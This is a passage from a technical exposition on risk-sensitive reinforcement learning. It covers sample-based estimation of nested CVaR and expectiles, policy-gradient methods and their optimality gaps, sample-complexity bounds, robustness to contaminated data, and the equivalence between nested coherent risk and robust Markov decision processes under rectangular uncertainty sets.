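The same rule fails for risk because a maximum over densities is not linear in the transition probabilities. A single sampled next state $s'$ gives an empirical distribution with one outcome, and the CVaR of a constant is that constant at any level. The sampled risk is therefore $V(s')$, which averages to the expected value of $V$. In the machine example, an owner who learns this way at $\alpha = 0.5$ ends up with the risk-neutral values and keeps running the machine, although servicing it has the lower nested risk.

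With several draws of the next state, the program can apply the risk measure to the observed frequencies. For CVaR the estimate is still too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, because CVaR is concave in the probabilities. For the robot's shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$, the average estimate is 12 with one draw, 45.2 with five and 53.3 with twenty, while the true CVaR is 55. The bias disappears as the number of draws grows, but all the draws must come from the same state and action, which usually requires a simulator. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, combine such sampling with convex optimisation for general coherent measures. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value with probability one, although the bias remains at any fixed number of draws.

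### Updates from one or two transitions

CVaR avoids this problem because it is a minimum of expectations. For a fixed threshold $t$, the quantity $t + \tfrac1\alpha\max(V(s')-t,0)$ from a single transition is an unbiased estimate of the expression that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimizes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang describe how to make $t$ part of the action, so that the program chooses the threshold and the original action together. For the shortcut at $t = 10$, the sampled quantity is 460 after a crash and 10 otherwise, and its mean is exactly 55. But its standard deviation is 135, compared with about 30 for the cost itself, and this standard deviation grows as $\alpha$ falls.

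The program also has to find the best $t$. If it picks the best $t$ for each small batch of draws, it gets back the CVaR of the observed frequencies, bias included. It must therefore learn $t$ over many updates. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, do this with two estimates for every state and action, one for the VaR, $q$, and one for the CVaR, $Q$. In terms of costs, let $y = c + \gamma V(s')$ be the sampled cost plus the discounted value of the next state. After each transition:

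1. Raise $q$ by $\eta_q(1-\alpha)$ if $y > q$, and lower it by $\eta_q\alpha$ otherwise. The two movements balance when $y$ exceeds $q$ with probability $\alpha$, which is what defines the VaR.
2. Move $Q$ a small step towards $q + \tfrac1\alpha\max(y-q,0)$.

The step size for $q$ is much larger, so $q$ practically settles before $Q$ changes much. Luo and Delage prove that $Q$ converges to the nested CVaR of a fixed policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the random costs have bounded densities, the estimates stay bounded, and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates.

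The expectile is a coherent measure that doesn't need the extra variable. It is the number $y$ that minimises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-y,0)^2\big] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y-Z,0)^2\big],$$

with a weight $w$ between one half, which gives the mean, and 1. A program can learn it with the ordinary update by multiplying unpleasant surprises by $w$ and pleasant ones by $1-w$. The envelope contains the densities whose highest value is at most $w/(1-w)$ times their lowest. At $w = 0.8$ the adversary multiplies the probability of a crash by 3.08 and those of the other outcomes by 0.77, and the shortcut has a risk of 32.3.

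A risk measure is elicitable if its value minimises an average loss, as the expectile does. CVaR alone isn't elicitable, but the pair of VaR and CVaR is. In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) use a loss for the pair to train neural networks that hedge an option on a basket of assets by trading the assets daily for a year. This loss avoids nested simulation, in which every risk estimate needs fresh draws of the next state. But training was unstable or diverged until they shifted all values by a constant, into a region where the loss curves more strongly. By translation invariance, the shift doesn't change the best policy. The losses most sensitive to the tail were the most accurate when there were enough tail samples. At extreme levels, where such samples are sparse, losses whose gradients level off could be more stable.

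A more radical remedy is to change the risk measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang define a mini-batch measure as the average result of drawing $N$ next states and applying a coherent measure to the draws. This average is also coherent, and one batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. If the measure applied to the draws is their worst value, the risk of the shortcut is 22.2 for $N = 2$ and 45.2 for $N = 5$. The second number is also the mean of the biased CVaR estimate from five draws, since the worst fifth of five draws is the highest one. So someone content with this milder measure has no bias to correct.

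### Following the gradient

Adjusting a policy directly is often easier when there are many states or continuous actions. A policy-gradient method parameterizes the policy by $\psi$, estimates how the objective changes with $\psi$, and moves $\psi$ in the direction that lowers the objective. For nested coherent risk, this approach began with the gradient formula that Tamar and colleagues derived in 2015.

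The value of a policy $\pi$ contains a maximum over densities at every state. When $\psi$ changes, the averaged transition probabilities $P_\pi(s'|s)$ change, and so do the values of the next states and the worst density itself. By the envelope theorem, the change in the worst density has no first-order effect, as long as every constraint on the density enters with its Lagrange multiplier. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the condition that the density averages to one, and $\lambda_i$ the one for the constraint $f_i \le 0$. (Equality constraints add similar terms.) Differentiating the inner problem at the worst density $\xi^*$ then gives

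$$\nabla V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'} \nabla P_\pi(s'|s)\Big[\xi^*(s')\big(V(s')-\lambda\big) - \sum_i\lambda_i\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial P(s')}\Big] + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'|s)\,\xi^*(s')\,\nabla V(s').$$

The last term contains the same gradient one step later, at a state drawn with the reweighted probabilities. Substituting repeatedly, and writing $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

$$\nabla V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,h(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

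where $h(s,a)$ is $\gamma$ times the sum of the square bracket weighted by $P(s'|s,a)$. For CVaR the constraints don't involve $P$ and $\lambda$ is the VaR $q(s)$ of the next state's value, so the formula becomes short:

$$h(s,a) = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max\big(V(s')-q(s),0\big).$$

An action counts against the policy only to the extent that it leads to values above the VaR.

Tamar and colleagues estimate the gradient with an actor and a critic. The critic approximates the value function of the current policy. The actor uses this approximation to find the worst densities, simulates a trajectory with the reweighted transitions, and samples several more next states at each state it visits to estimate $h$. They aim only for a local optimum, and their numerical example is a one-step choice among three assets.

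Reweighted transitions can rarely be sampled outside a simulator. One can instead follow the real transitions and multiply each sample by the densities along its path, but this product can reach $(1/\alpha)^t$ after $t$ steps, which is about a million for $\alpha = 0.25$ and ten steps. Huang and colleagues instead estimate a single ratio for each state, the frequency of visits under the reweighted transitions divided by the frequency under the real ones. They tested both methods on a 4 by 12 grid where the shortest path runs beside a cliff. With the product weights, the gradient diverged, and the program learned a policy only on a 2 by 4 grid.

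With the ratios, the program found the longer, safer path at $\alpha = 0.25$. It also took the longer path in a version without slipping, where the shortest path is optimal at every level. This is probably because the envelope in this method also reweights the policy's own random choices, so the edge of the cliff is rated as risky while the program still explores at random.

### How far the result can be from the best policy

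In the risk-neutral case, a policy whose gradient is zero is optimal, if the policy can choose any action probabilities and visits all the relevant states. Huang and colleagues prove that this fails for nested risk. Their example, described earlier, has one action that costs 1 with probability 0.8 and another that always costs 0.5. If the policy picks the risky action with probability $p$, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is $0.5 + 0.8p$ up to $p = 0.625$ and 1 beyond that. The best choice is $p = 0$, with a risk of 0.5, but a program that starts at $p = 0.7$ computes a gradient of zero and stays at a risk of 1. The gradient is zero because the tail consists entirely of the worst cost, and lowering $p$ slightly doesn't change it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the risk is flat from $p = 0.125$.

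The general bound on the distance from the best policy has the form

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_*(s_0) \le D\,(G + \varepsilon_L + \varepsilon_U).$$

Here $G$ measures how much improvement is still available according to the gradient, and $D$ measures how poorly the current policy covers the states that the best policy visits. The terms $\varepsilon_L$ and $\varepsilon_U$ come from the nonlinearity of the risk measure, and both are zero for the expectation. For CVaR, $\varepsilon_U$ is zero, but the bound on $\varepsilon_L$ grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the inequality holds with equality. More training reduces only $G$, so it doesn't remove the error from $\varepsilon_L$.

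Later results are more encouraging, but they use a different objective or update. According to *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026), Yu and Ying proved in 2023 that gradient steps reach the global optimum for expected conditional risk measures, which average the one-step risks instead of nesting them. Their proof assumes the exact gradient, not an estimate from samples.

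Luo and Delage keep the nesting but apply the risk measure to each action separately, then average over the policy's choices. In the two-action example, the risk becomes $0.5 + 0.5p$. The slope is now positive everywhere, so the flat stretch disappears. They also replace the true gradient with a surrogate that treats the Q-factors as constants and needs no reweighted transitions. Each small step lowers the average Q-factor in every state, so by monotonicity the nested risk can't rise. For a softmax policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to exponentials of the parameters, they prove convergence to the optimum. The proof assumes a separate parameter for each state-action pair, exact Q-factors at every step and a positive weight on every state.

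The experiments were less clear-cut. In two small grid worlds, the CVaR version learned the safe path at $\alpha = 0.1$. For a simulated moon landing and a pole-balancing task, both with neural networks, Luo and Delage considered levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and chose 0.9, which is close to risk-neutral. Even so, the CVaR version did slightly worse than a risk-neutral baseline at landing, though it avoided the noisy region more often. Performance dropped when $\alpha$ was too small, and they suspect that strong risk aversion discourages exploration.

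### How many samples are enough

The simplest learner with a simulator draws equally many next states for every state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the truth and runs value iteration. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analyse it for nested CVaR with $S$ states, $A$ actions and one-step rewards between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that guarantees an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in every state is at most

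$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2\varepsilon^2},$$

while in the hardest problems any method needs at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Up to constants and logarithms, the risk-neutral problem needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ nested CVaR takes between 190 and 4,000 times as many. A factor of $1/\alpha$ is expected, since only a fraction $\alpha$ of the draws lands in the tail. It is not known whether the second factor of $1/\alpha$ is necessary. If $\alpha$ is so small that only the worst possible next state counts, a different algorithm needs about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability.

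Learning is much harder without a simulator, because the program has to reach the states on its own. Deng and colleagues convert the earlier bounds from *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* to the same scale, and both the upper and the lower bound contain $1/\alpha$ to a power close to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The adversary can make a path certain even if each step has a true probability of only $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a program would see such a ten-step path once in ten billion attempts on average.

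*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows that, even with a simulator, the number of samples needed for the nested entropic measure grows as $e^{\theta/(1-\gamma)}$. This factor is about 22,000 for $\theta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its exponent matches that of the lower bound, whereas the best earlier guarantee contained the square of the factor.

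### When there are too many states for a table

A program that can't visit every state has to generalise from the ones it has seen. Ruszczyński and Zhang assume that $d$ known features $\varphi_j(s,a)$, which are non-negative and sum to one, describe each state and action, and that the one-step risk is

$$\rho_{s,a}(V) = \sum_{j=1}^d \varphi_j(s,a)\,\rho_j(V),$$

with unknown coherent measures $\rho_j$, called risk patterns, that are the same everywhere. The cost is also a weighted sum of the features. For a delivery robot, the patterns might be the risks of dry floor, wet floor and stairs. The Q-factor is then linear in the features, so learning means estimating $d$ weights for each step.

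The algorithm uses a mini-batch measure and repeats the following in every episode:

1. Go backwards from the last step. For every stored transition, apply the coherent measure to the current values of its $N$ sampled next states and add the cost.
2. Fit these targets to the features by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The regression averages over many batches, which is all that an unbiased target requires.
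3. Subtract a bonus that is larger for combinations of features that have rarely occurred, and limit the result to between 0 and $H$. The program then tries unfamiliar actions because they look cheap.
4. Go forwards, taking the action with the lowest estimate in each state. Draw $N$ next states and continue from one of them, chosen at random.

Regret is the total excess of the risks of the policies used over the lowest possible risk. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order $d^{3/2}HN^{H-1}\sqrt{K}$ for $N \ge 2$. The bound on the average excess per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt K$. Learning from trajectories run forwards again introduces the factor $N^{H-1}$, because the risk of a non-negative cost can be up to $N$ times its mean and the proof uses this at every step. A milder risk measure replaces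 $N$ with a smaller base. The mixture in the experiments gives equal weight to the mean and the worse of two draws, so its base is 1.5 instead of 2. Over eight steps, the corresponding factor in the bound, the sum of the powers of the base from 0 to 7, is 49 instead of 255, compared with 8 in the risk-neutral case.

The pattern assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose dry floor never causes a crash, wet floor always causes one at a cost of 100, and a half-wet stretch is equally likely to behave like either. If risk is the expected cost of the worse of two independent draws, the half-wet stretch has a risk of 75, because at least one draw is a crash with probability 0.75. Averaging the risks of the two patterns gives 50. The formula for the risk is therefore generally only an approximation when the features describe mixtures of transition probabilities.

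In one test problem with a known solution, eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and each must be permanently assigned to one of eight workers. The reward is the job's value times the worker's weight, given either directly or as an all-or-nothing gamble with the same mean. The best possible average is 2.4492. After 5,000 risk-neutral training episodes on the gamble version with batches of two, the program reached 2.4486 in 1,907 seconds. A "lazy" version, which recomputes the best actions for old samples only 1% of the time, reached 2.4488 in 835 seconds, but the regret theorem doesn't cover it.

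For rewards paid outright, Ruszczyński and Zhang also derive the exact risk-averse solution, which is the risk-neutral policy under a reweighted distribution of job values. When job values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the reweighted density falls from 1.5 at value 0 to 0.5 at value 1.

The table compares the learned policies. Higher rewards are better here. The last row is an investment problem with eight rounds. In each round, the program spreads three units of capital over five options with unknown returns.

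| Problem | Mean, risk-neutral | Mean, risk-averse | Standard deviation, risk-neutral | Standard deviation, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, reward paid outright | 2.45 | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Jobs, all-or-nothing reward | 2.45 | 2.43 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Investment, eight rounds | 13.01 | 12.96 | 2.41 | 2.34 |

The risk-averse policies give up at most 1% of the mean and reduce the standard deviation by 1% to 4%. Ruszczyński and Zhang say that risk is hard to control in the job problem. The standard deviation is only a rough check, because the algorithm minimises nested risk, which they don't report. With four investment rounds instead of eight, the risk-averse policy sometimes had the higher mean as well, perhaps because caution compensates for crude features.

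### A few wrong data points

All of these guarantees assume that the samples come from the true process. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, ask what happens if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability moves to a false cost $K$. If a measure is concave in the probabilities, as CVaR is, the new risk is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho(Z) + \varepsilon K,$$

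which has no upper limit as $K$ grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The argument extends to any maximum of such measures, and so to every law-invariant coherent measure on a continuous range of outcomes. VaR barely moves as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $\alpha$.

The mean is just as fragile in this sense, but false records shift CVaR more. Suppose one in a thousand records of the shortcut wrongly shows a cost of 10,000. The mean rises from 12 to 22 and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ from 55 to 105, while the VaR stays at 10. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the CVaR rises from 100 to 298. When a fraction $\varepsilon < \alpha$ of the records show a large false cost $K$, the CVaR rises by roughly $\varepsilon K/\alpha$, which is $1/\alpha$ times the rise in the mean. Shapiro and Li note that some people consider this sensitivity an advantage, because real disasters also look like outliers.

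In a decision process with bounded costs, the error is finite but accumulates over time. If the estimated transition probabilities misplace at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability for each state and action, and the values span a range $R$, the one-step CVaR is wrong by at most $\varepsilon R/\alpha$. By the contraction argument, the optimal nested risk is wrong by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is $180\,\varepsilon R$, against $9\,\varepsilon R$ for the mean. If one transition in a hundred is wrong, the bound for the nested risk is $1.8R$, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of values. Small levels also leave few draws to average. At $\alpha = 0.01$ with 100 draws for a state and action, the estimate of the CVaR is the highest draw, so a single false record can determine it.

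Han and colleagues protect against scarce data by keeping a probability distribution over possible transition models, updating it with each observation, and applying a second coherent risk measure to it. For example, the second measure might average the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ over the worse half of the plausible models. As the data accumulate, the distribution narrows around the process that generated them, and the extra caution fades. But if one record in a thousand is false, the distribution narrows around the contaminated process, so more data of the same kind don't correct the error.

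## Why is the problem equivalent to planning against uncertain transition probabilities?

The density appears in the risk-averse Bellman equation only as a factor that multiplies the transition probability. Write $q(s') = P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')$ for the product, and $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ for the set of all $q$ that the densities in $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ produce. The equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

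This is the Bellman equation of a robust Markov decision process. In such a process the decision maker knows only a set that contains the transition probabilities, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst model in the set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar published *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui published their own version.

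For CVaR and EVaR the sets are the ones already used to find the worst density:

$$\mathcal{Q}_{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a) = \Big\{ q : q(s') \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}P(s'|s,a) \text{ for all } s' \Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{Q}_{\mathrm{EVaR}}(s,a) = \Big\{ q : \sum_{s'} q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{P(s'|s,a)} \le \log\tfrac{1}{\alpha} \Big\},$$

where $q$ is always a probability distribution. The EVaR set is a ball around $P$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.1, the CVaR set at $\alpha = 0.5$ contains every breakdown probability from 0 to 0.2, and the adversary picks 0.2.

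Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that minimising nested CVaR is equivalent to solving the robust problem with the first of these sets. By "equivalent" he means that the two problems have the same states and the same best action in every state, whatever the costs and probabilities. He extended the result to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. For these, the adversary may give any group of next states with original probability $t$ a total probability of at most $g(t)$, where $g$ is concave and rises from 0 to 1. CVaR alone has $g(t) = \min(t/\alpha, 1)$. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ gives $g(0.1) = 0.3$ and $g(0.3) = 0.65$, so on the robot's shortcut the adversary gives a crash probability 0.3 and a delay 0.35. The mean cost is then 33.5, which equals the risk under that mixture.

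Osogami also lets the cost of a step be random and applies the risk measure separately to the cost and to the next state's value, which creates two adversaries. If a large bill and a breakdown each have probability 0.1 and are independent, two CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.5$ raise the probability of both together from 0.01 to 0.04. A single CVaR of the sum would raise it only to 0.02.

### One model that explains the whole policy

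The equivalence holds for whole policies as well as single steps. Let $V$ solve the robust Bellman equation, and let $q^*$ be a model that attains the maximum in it at every state and action. $V$ then satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation with transition probabilities $q^*$, so no policy has an expected cost below $V$ under $q^*$. A policy that takes the minimising actions has an expected cost of at most $V$ under every model in the set, because at each step the expected value of $V$ under that model is at most the maximum. The policy and $q^*$ are therefore best responses to each other, and the optimal cost is the same whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first.

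So someone who minimises nested risk acts exactly like a risk-neutral planner who believes the transition probabilities are $q^*$. The cautious owner at $\alpha = 0.5$ services the machine, as a risk-neutral owner would if it broke down with probability 0.2. But the planner can't write down $q^*$ in advance, because it depends on the costs through $V$.

The robust form also makes nested risk easier to interpret. Nested risk is defined by a long chain of brackets, which Osogami says hides its meaning. In the robust form, the nested risk of a policy is the highest expected total cost under any model that the adversary can assemble from the one-step sets. Bäuerle and Glauner also use the link to robust problems to interpret the recursion globally. With an infinite horizon, the adversary can use the same $q^*$ at every step. With a finite horizon, the worst model may change from step to step,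 and Osogami handles this by treating the same state at different times as separate states.

The equivalence needs more care when policies are randomized. In Tamar and colleagues' version, the adversary can also reweight the policy's action probabilities, so the set of models depends on the policy. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, apply the risk measure to each action separately and then average over actions, so the set doesn't depend on the policy, as in a standard robust MDP. They prove that exact gradient steps on the action probabilities converge to the optimum in this version.

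### From a set of models back to a risk measure

Now start from a robust process with a non-empty, convex and compact set $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ for each state and action, from which the adversary chooses independently. Define

$$\rho_{s,a}(V) = \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s').$$

This measure is coherent for the same reasons as a maximum over densities.

To express $\rho_{s,a}$ with densities, we need reference probabilities $P(\cdot|s,a)$ such that every $q$ in the set has $q(s') = 0$ whenever $P(s'|s,a) = 0$. Otherwise, two costs that differ only in a next state with reference probability zero could have different risks. Under this condition, $\xi(s') = q(s')/P(s'|s,a)$ is a density on the next states with positive reference probability. Dividing by fixed positive numbers keeps the set convex and compact, so these densities form the risk envelope.

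A suitable reference distribution always exists. For each next state that has positive probability under some distribution in the set, we can choose one such distribution and then average all those chosen. The average is in the set because the set is convex, and it gives positive probability to every next state that the adversary's choice could make possible.

Different reference probabilities can give the same set, though. With a breakdown probability of 0.1 and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary can choose any probability from 0 to 0.2, and the same is true with a breakdown probability of 0.05 and $\alpha = 0.25$. Two owners with these models make the same decisions at every possible repair cost, although one thinks the machine is twice as likely to break down as the other does. A third owner, who has no estimate but is sure that the probability is at most 0.2, also behaves the same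 way.

### An adversary who pays

Convex risk measures that are not positively homogeneous have a penalty instead of an envelope, and the penalty carries over to the robust problem:

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{q} \Big[ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s') - D\big(q, P(\cdot|s,a)\big) \Big] \Big\}.$$

The adversary can now choose any distribution but incurs a penalty $D$ for moving away from $P$. Zhang and colleagues call this a soft robust Markov decision process. They prove that it has the same values and optimal policies as the problem that uses the convex risk measure with penalty $D$. The ordinary robust process is the special case in which $D$ is zero inside the set of allowed distributions and infinite outside it.

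For the entropic risk measure, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence times $1/\theta$. This adversary changes the probabilities more when all costs grow, unlike an adversary limited by an envelope. It therefore distorts the model most where mistakes add the most cost, which may not be where the model is least reliable.

Osogami derives the entropic case for the classical objective of minimising $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$, where $Z$ is an undiscounted total cost and the adversary is penalised for the divergence at each step. The paper gives the weight on the divergence as $\theta$, but it should be $1/\theta$, as in Grand-Clément. Otherwise, a more risk-averse planner would face a more heavily penalised adversary.

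Zhang and colleagues recommend the soft version when nobody can say exactly which models belong in the set. The planner still has to make the difficult choice of how heavily to penalize divergence.

### Why rectangular sets are easy

In all of these problems, the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choices at the others. The set of models is therefore state-action rectangular (sa-rectangular), meaning it is the Cartesian product of the sets $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$. Nested risk always produces such a set because it applies a risk measure separately at each state and action.

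The Bellman equation uses a worst distribution for each state and action separately, so these distributions must together form a single model that the adversary may choose. Rectangularity guarantees this because it makes the set of permitted models a product set. Grand-Clément points out that ordinary dynamic programming relies on the same property of policies, since the action at one state doesn't restrict the actions at others. For a fixed policy, the adversary has its own Markov decision process, with the same states and the permitted distributions as actions, which value iteration and policy iteration can solve.

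A weaker condition, state-wise rectangularity (s-rectangularity), keeps the states independent but lets the adversary's choices for different actions at one state depend on each other. The single divergence budget for two shortcuts, described earlier, is an example. The Bellman equation still holds if the set is also convex and compact, but the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, where the first is blocked with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Choosing a blocked door has a cost of 1, and the adversary picks $p$ between 0 and 1. Always choosing the same door has a worst-case cost of 1, but choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected cost of 0.5 for every $p$. Under state-action rectangularity, the adversary could block both doors, so the coin toss would also have a worst-case cost of 1.

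Convexity also matters here. Grand-Clément considers a similar problem in which the adversary must choose $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ once and for all. Suppose the robot returns to the doors every second step, incurs the cost of a blocked door one step after choosing it, and discounts by 0.9. Tossing a coin every time has an expected cost of 2.37. A robot that tosses the coin once and remembers which door was open has an expected cost of only 0.45, so the best policy depends on history. If the adversary can also choose $p = 0.5$, the robot may learn nothing useful from past outcomes, and the lowest achievable cost is again 2.37. Convexity isn't necessary for sa-rectangular sets, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

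### What rectangularity excludes

Many unknown quantities affect several states at once. Suppose wind delays a drone with probability $p$ on the way out and $1-p$ on the way back, where $p$ is unknown and each delay costs 10. The expected cost of the round trip is 10 for every $p$. A rectangular set allows $p$ to differ between the two legs, so its worst case is $p=1$ on the way out and $p=0$ on the way back, with a cost of 20. If a van could do the job for 15, a planner using the rectangular set would choose the van, even though the drone has a lower expected cost for every fixed $p$.

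When states share an uncertain parameter, the best action in a state can depend on where the process might have started. In a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, state A has cost $p$, which is unknown but between 0 and 1. In state B, the decision maker can incur no cost or take a gamble with an expected cost of $1-2p$. If the process is certain to start in B, the decision maker should decline the gamble, because its expected cost could be as high as 1. Now suppose the process starts in A or B with equal probability. Always declining has a worst-case expected cost of 0.5, at $p = 1$, and always gambling also has a worst case of 0.5, at $p = 0$. Deciding by a fair coin toss gives an expected cost of 0.25 for every $p$, because as $p$ rises, the gamble's falling cost offsets A's rising cost. An equation for B alone cannot produce this policy, because the policy depends on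 the chance of starting in A.

Without rectangularity, finding the worst model can be hard even for a single fixed policy. The proof that Grand-Clément presents starts from the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every city exactly once. A process travels along the roads and earns 1 at each visit to its home city. The probabilities of entering each city must sum to one, as must those of leaving it. This condition ties the states together, and under it the average time between visits home is at most the number of cities $n$. An adversary who wants these visits to be rare therefore does best if the process returns after exactly $n$ steps every time, which is possible only if the round trip exists. Computing the worst-case value thus decides whether the round trip exists. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves all large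 instances quickly.

One can still solve the robust Bellman equation for a non-rectangular set, but because the equation maximises at each state separately, its solution is the worst-case cost over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. This is an upper bound on the true worst-case cost, and in the drone example it can be twice as high. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right answer for all costs, discount factors and starting distributions only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular.

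That theorem allows costs that depend on the next state. If costs depend only on the present state and action, some non-rectangular sets also work. Suppose every transition distribution is a mixture, with known weights, of a few unknown distributions shared by all states, and the adversary picks each of these from its own set. For a given function $V$, the worst choice of each shared distribution is then the same in every state, so the worst cases found separately for each state agree. The risk patterns that Ruszczyński and Zhang use for learning have this form. Similarly, if ten machines have the same unknown breakdown probability and a breakdown is always bad, the highest possible probability is the worst case for every machine, so sharing the parameter creates no conflict.

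Even without rectangularity, a policy that is optimal at the start can, in some problems, remain optimal when the problem is solved again later. Xin and Goldberg (2013), in *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, study a shop that knows only the mean, variance and range of demand in each period, with demand independent across periods. They give conditions under which an optimal policy stays optimal, and examples in which no policy does.

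### Two reasons for the same set

A planner may use $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ either because they know the transition probabilities but dislike the spread of outcomes, or because they don't care about the spread but distrust the probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives the same two interpretations for the CVaR of the total cost, where a budget for modelling errors covers the whole trajectory.

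If the planner dislikes the spread, the size of the set expresses a preference, so more data may improve the estimate of $P$ but give no reason to change $\alpha$. The data should determine the size when the planner instead distrusts the model. If the set then contains the true model with probability at least 95%, the true expected cost of the robust policy is no higher than the computed worst case with at least that probability, because the worst case is taken over every model in the set.

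Suppose the owner of the machine has seen 10 breakdowns in 100 steps of running it. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the breakdown probability is about 0.164. Servicing is better whenever the adversary can raise the probability above 0.123, so the owner services the machine. After 100 breakdowns in 1,000 steps, the upper end falls to 0.117, so running the machine is better. An owner who chooses $\alpha = 0.5$ because they dislike breakdowns keeps servicing it no matter how many steps they have observed.

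The shape of the set may suit risk aversion under known probabilities better than doubt about estimated ones. If an outcome has occurred in 50 of 100 trials, the upper confidence bound on its probability is about 0.59, but CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ lets the adversary make the outcome certain, which is far more distrust than the data justify. Sets based on reweighting also never include a transition whose nominal probability is zero. This is sensible when the probabilities are known but rash when they are estimated, because a possible transition may be missing from the data.

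Rectangularity also means something different in each case. When the transition probabilities are known, it follows from evaluating risk step by step. When they are unknown, it is a strong assumption, because it means that data from one state gives no information about another and that the worst errors can occur everywhere at once. It also makes the statistical guarantee harder to obtain. With 100 state-action pairs and independent data, each set must contain its true distribution with probability about 99.95% for all of them to do so with probability 95%.

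A less conservative approach places a probability distribution over the plausible models and applies a second risk measure, such as CVaR, to a policy's expected cost under a randomly drawn model. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* shows that this generally breaks the Bellman equation. Among law-invariant measures, and under mild further conditions, only the worst case, the best case and the mean over models are compatible with it. Even with the mean, the problem is NP-hard if the model is drawn once and kept, but dynamic programming works if a new model is drawn at every step. Han and colleagues avoid the restriction on law-invariant measures by applying the second risk measure at each step. This works because the resulting score is not a law-invariant function of the policy's expected cost.

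The owner can have both reasons, in which case the two sets combine. The adversary first picks any $p$ from the confidence set and then any $q \le p/\alpha$. With 100 observations and $\alpha = 0.5$, the breakdown probability rises from 0.1 to 0.164 in the first step and doubles to 0.33 in the second. With 1,000 observations, the combined worst case is 0.23. If the true probability is 0.1, the worst case approaches 0.2 as data accumulate, because the factor of 2 reflects the owner's preference, which more data do not change.

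## How does step-by-step risk differ from the risk of the total cost?

The Bellman equation minimises nested risk, but someone who asks how risky a delivery trip is usually means total-cost risk, which applies one risk measure once to the trip's total cost $Z$. The two are equal for the mean, but for CVaR they can differ greatly, and the policies that minimise them can also differ.

### One cap or many

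Step-by-step (nested) risk and the risk of the total cost both apply to the same total, $Z$. Translation invariance lets a known cost move inside a coherent risk measure, and positive homogeneity lets a discount factor do the same. Moving everything inwards turns the nested risk into $\rho(\rho(\cdots\rho(Z)))$, with one application of $\rho$ for each transition. The two risks therefore differ only in the densities they allow on whole trajectories.

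Let $\Xi$ be any density on trajectories of $H$ transitions, and let $M_t$ be its conditional mean given the first $t$ transitions. $M_t$ is the factor by which the adversary has changed the probability of those $t$ transitions together, so $M_0 = 1$ and $M_H = \Xi$. With $\xi_t = M_t/M_{t-1}$ we get

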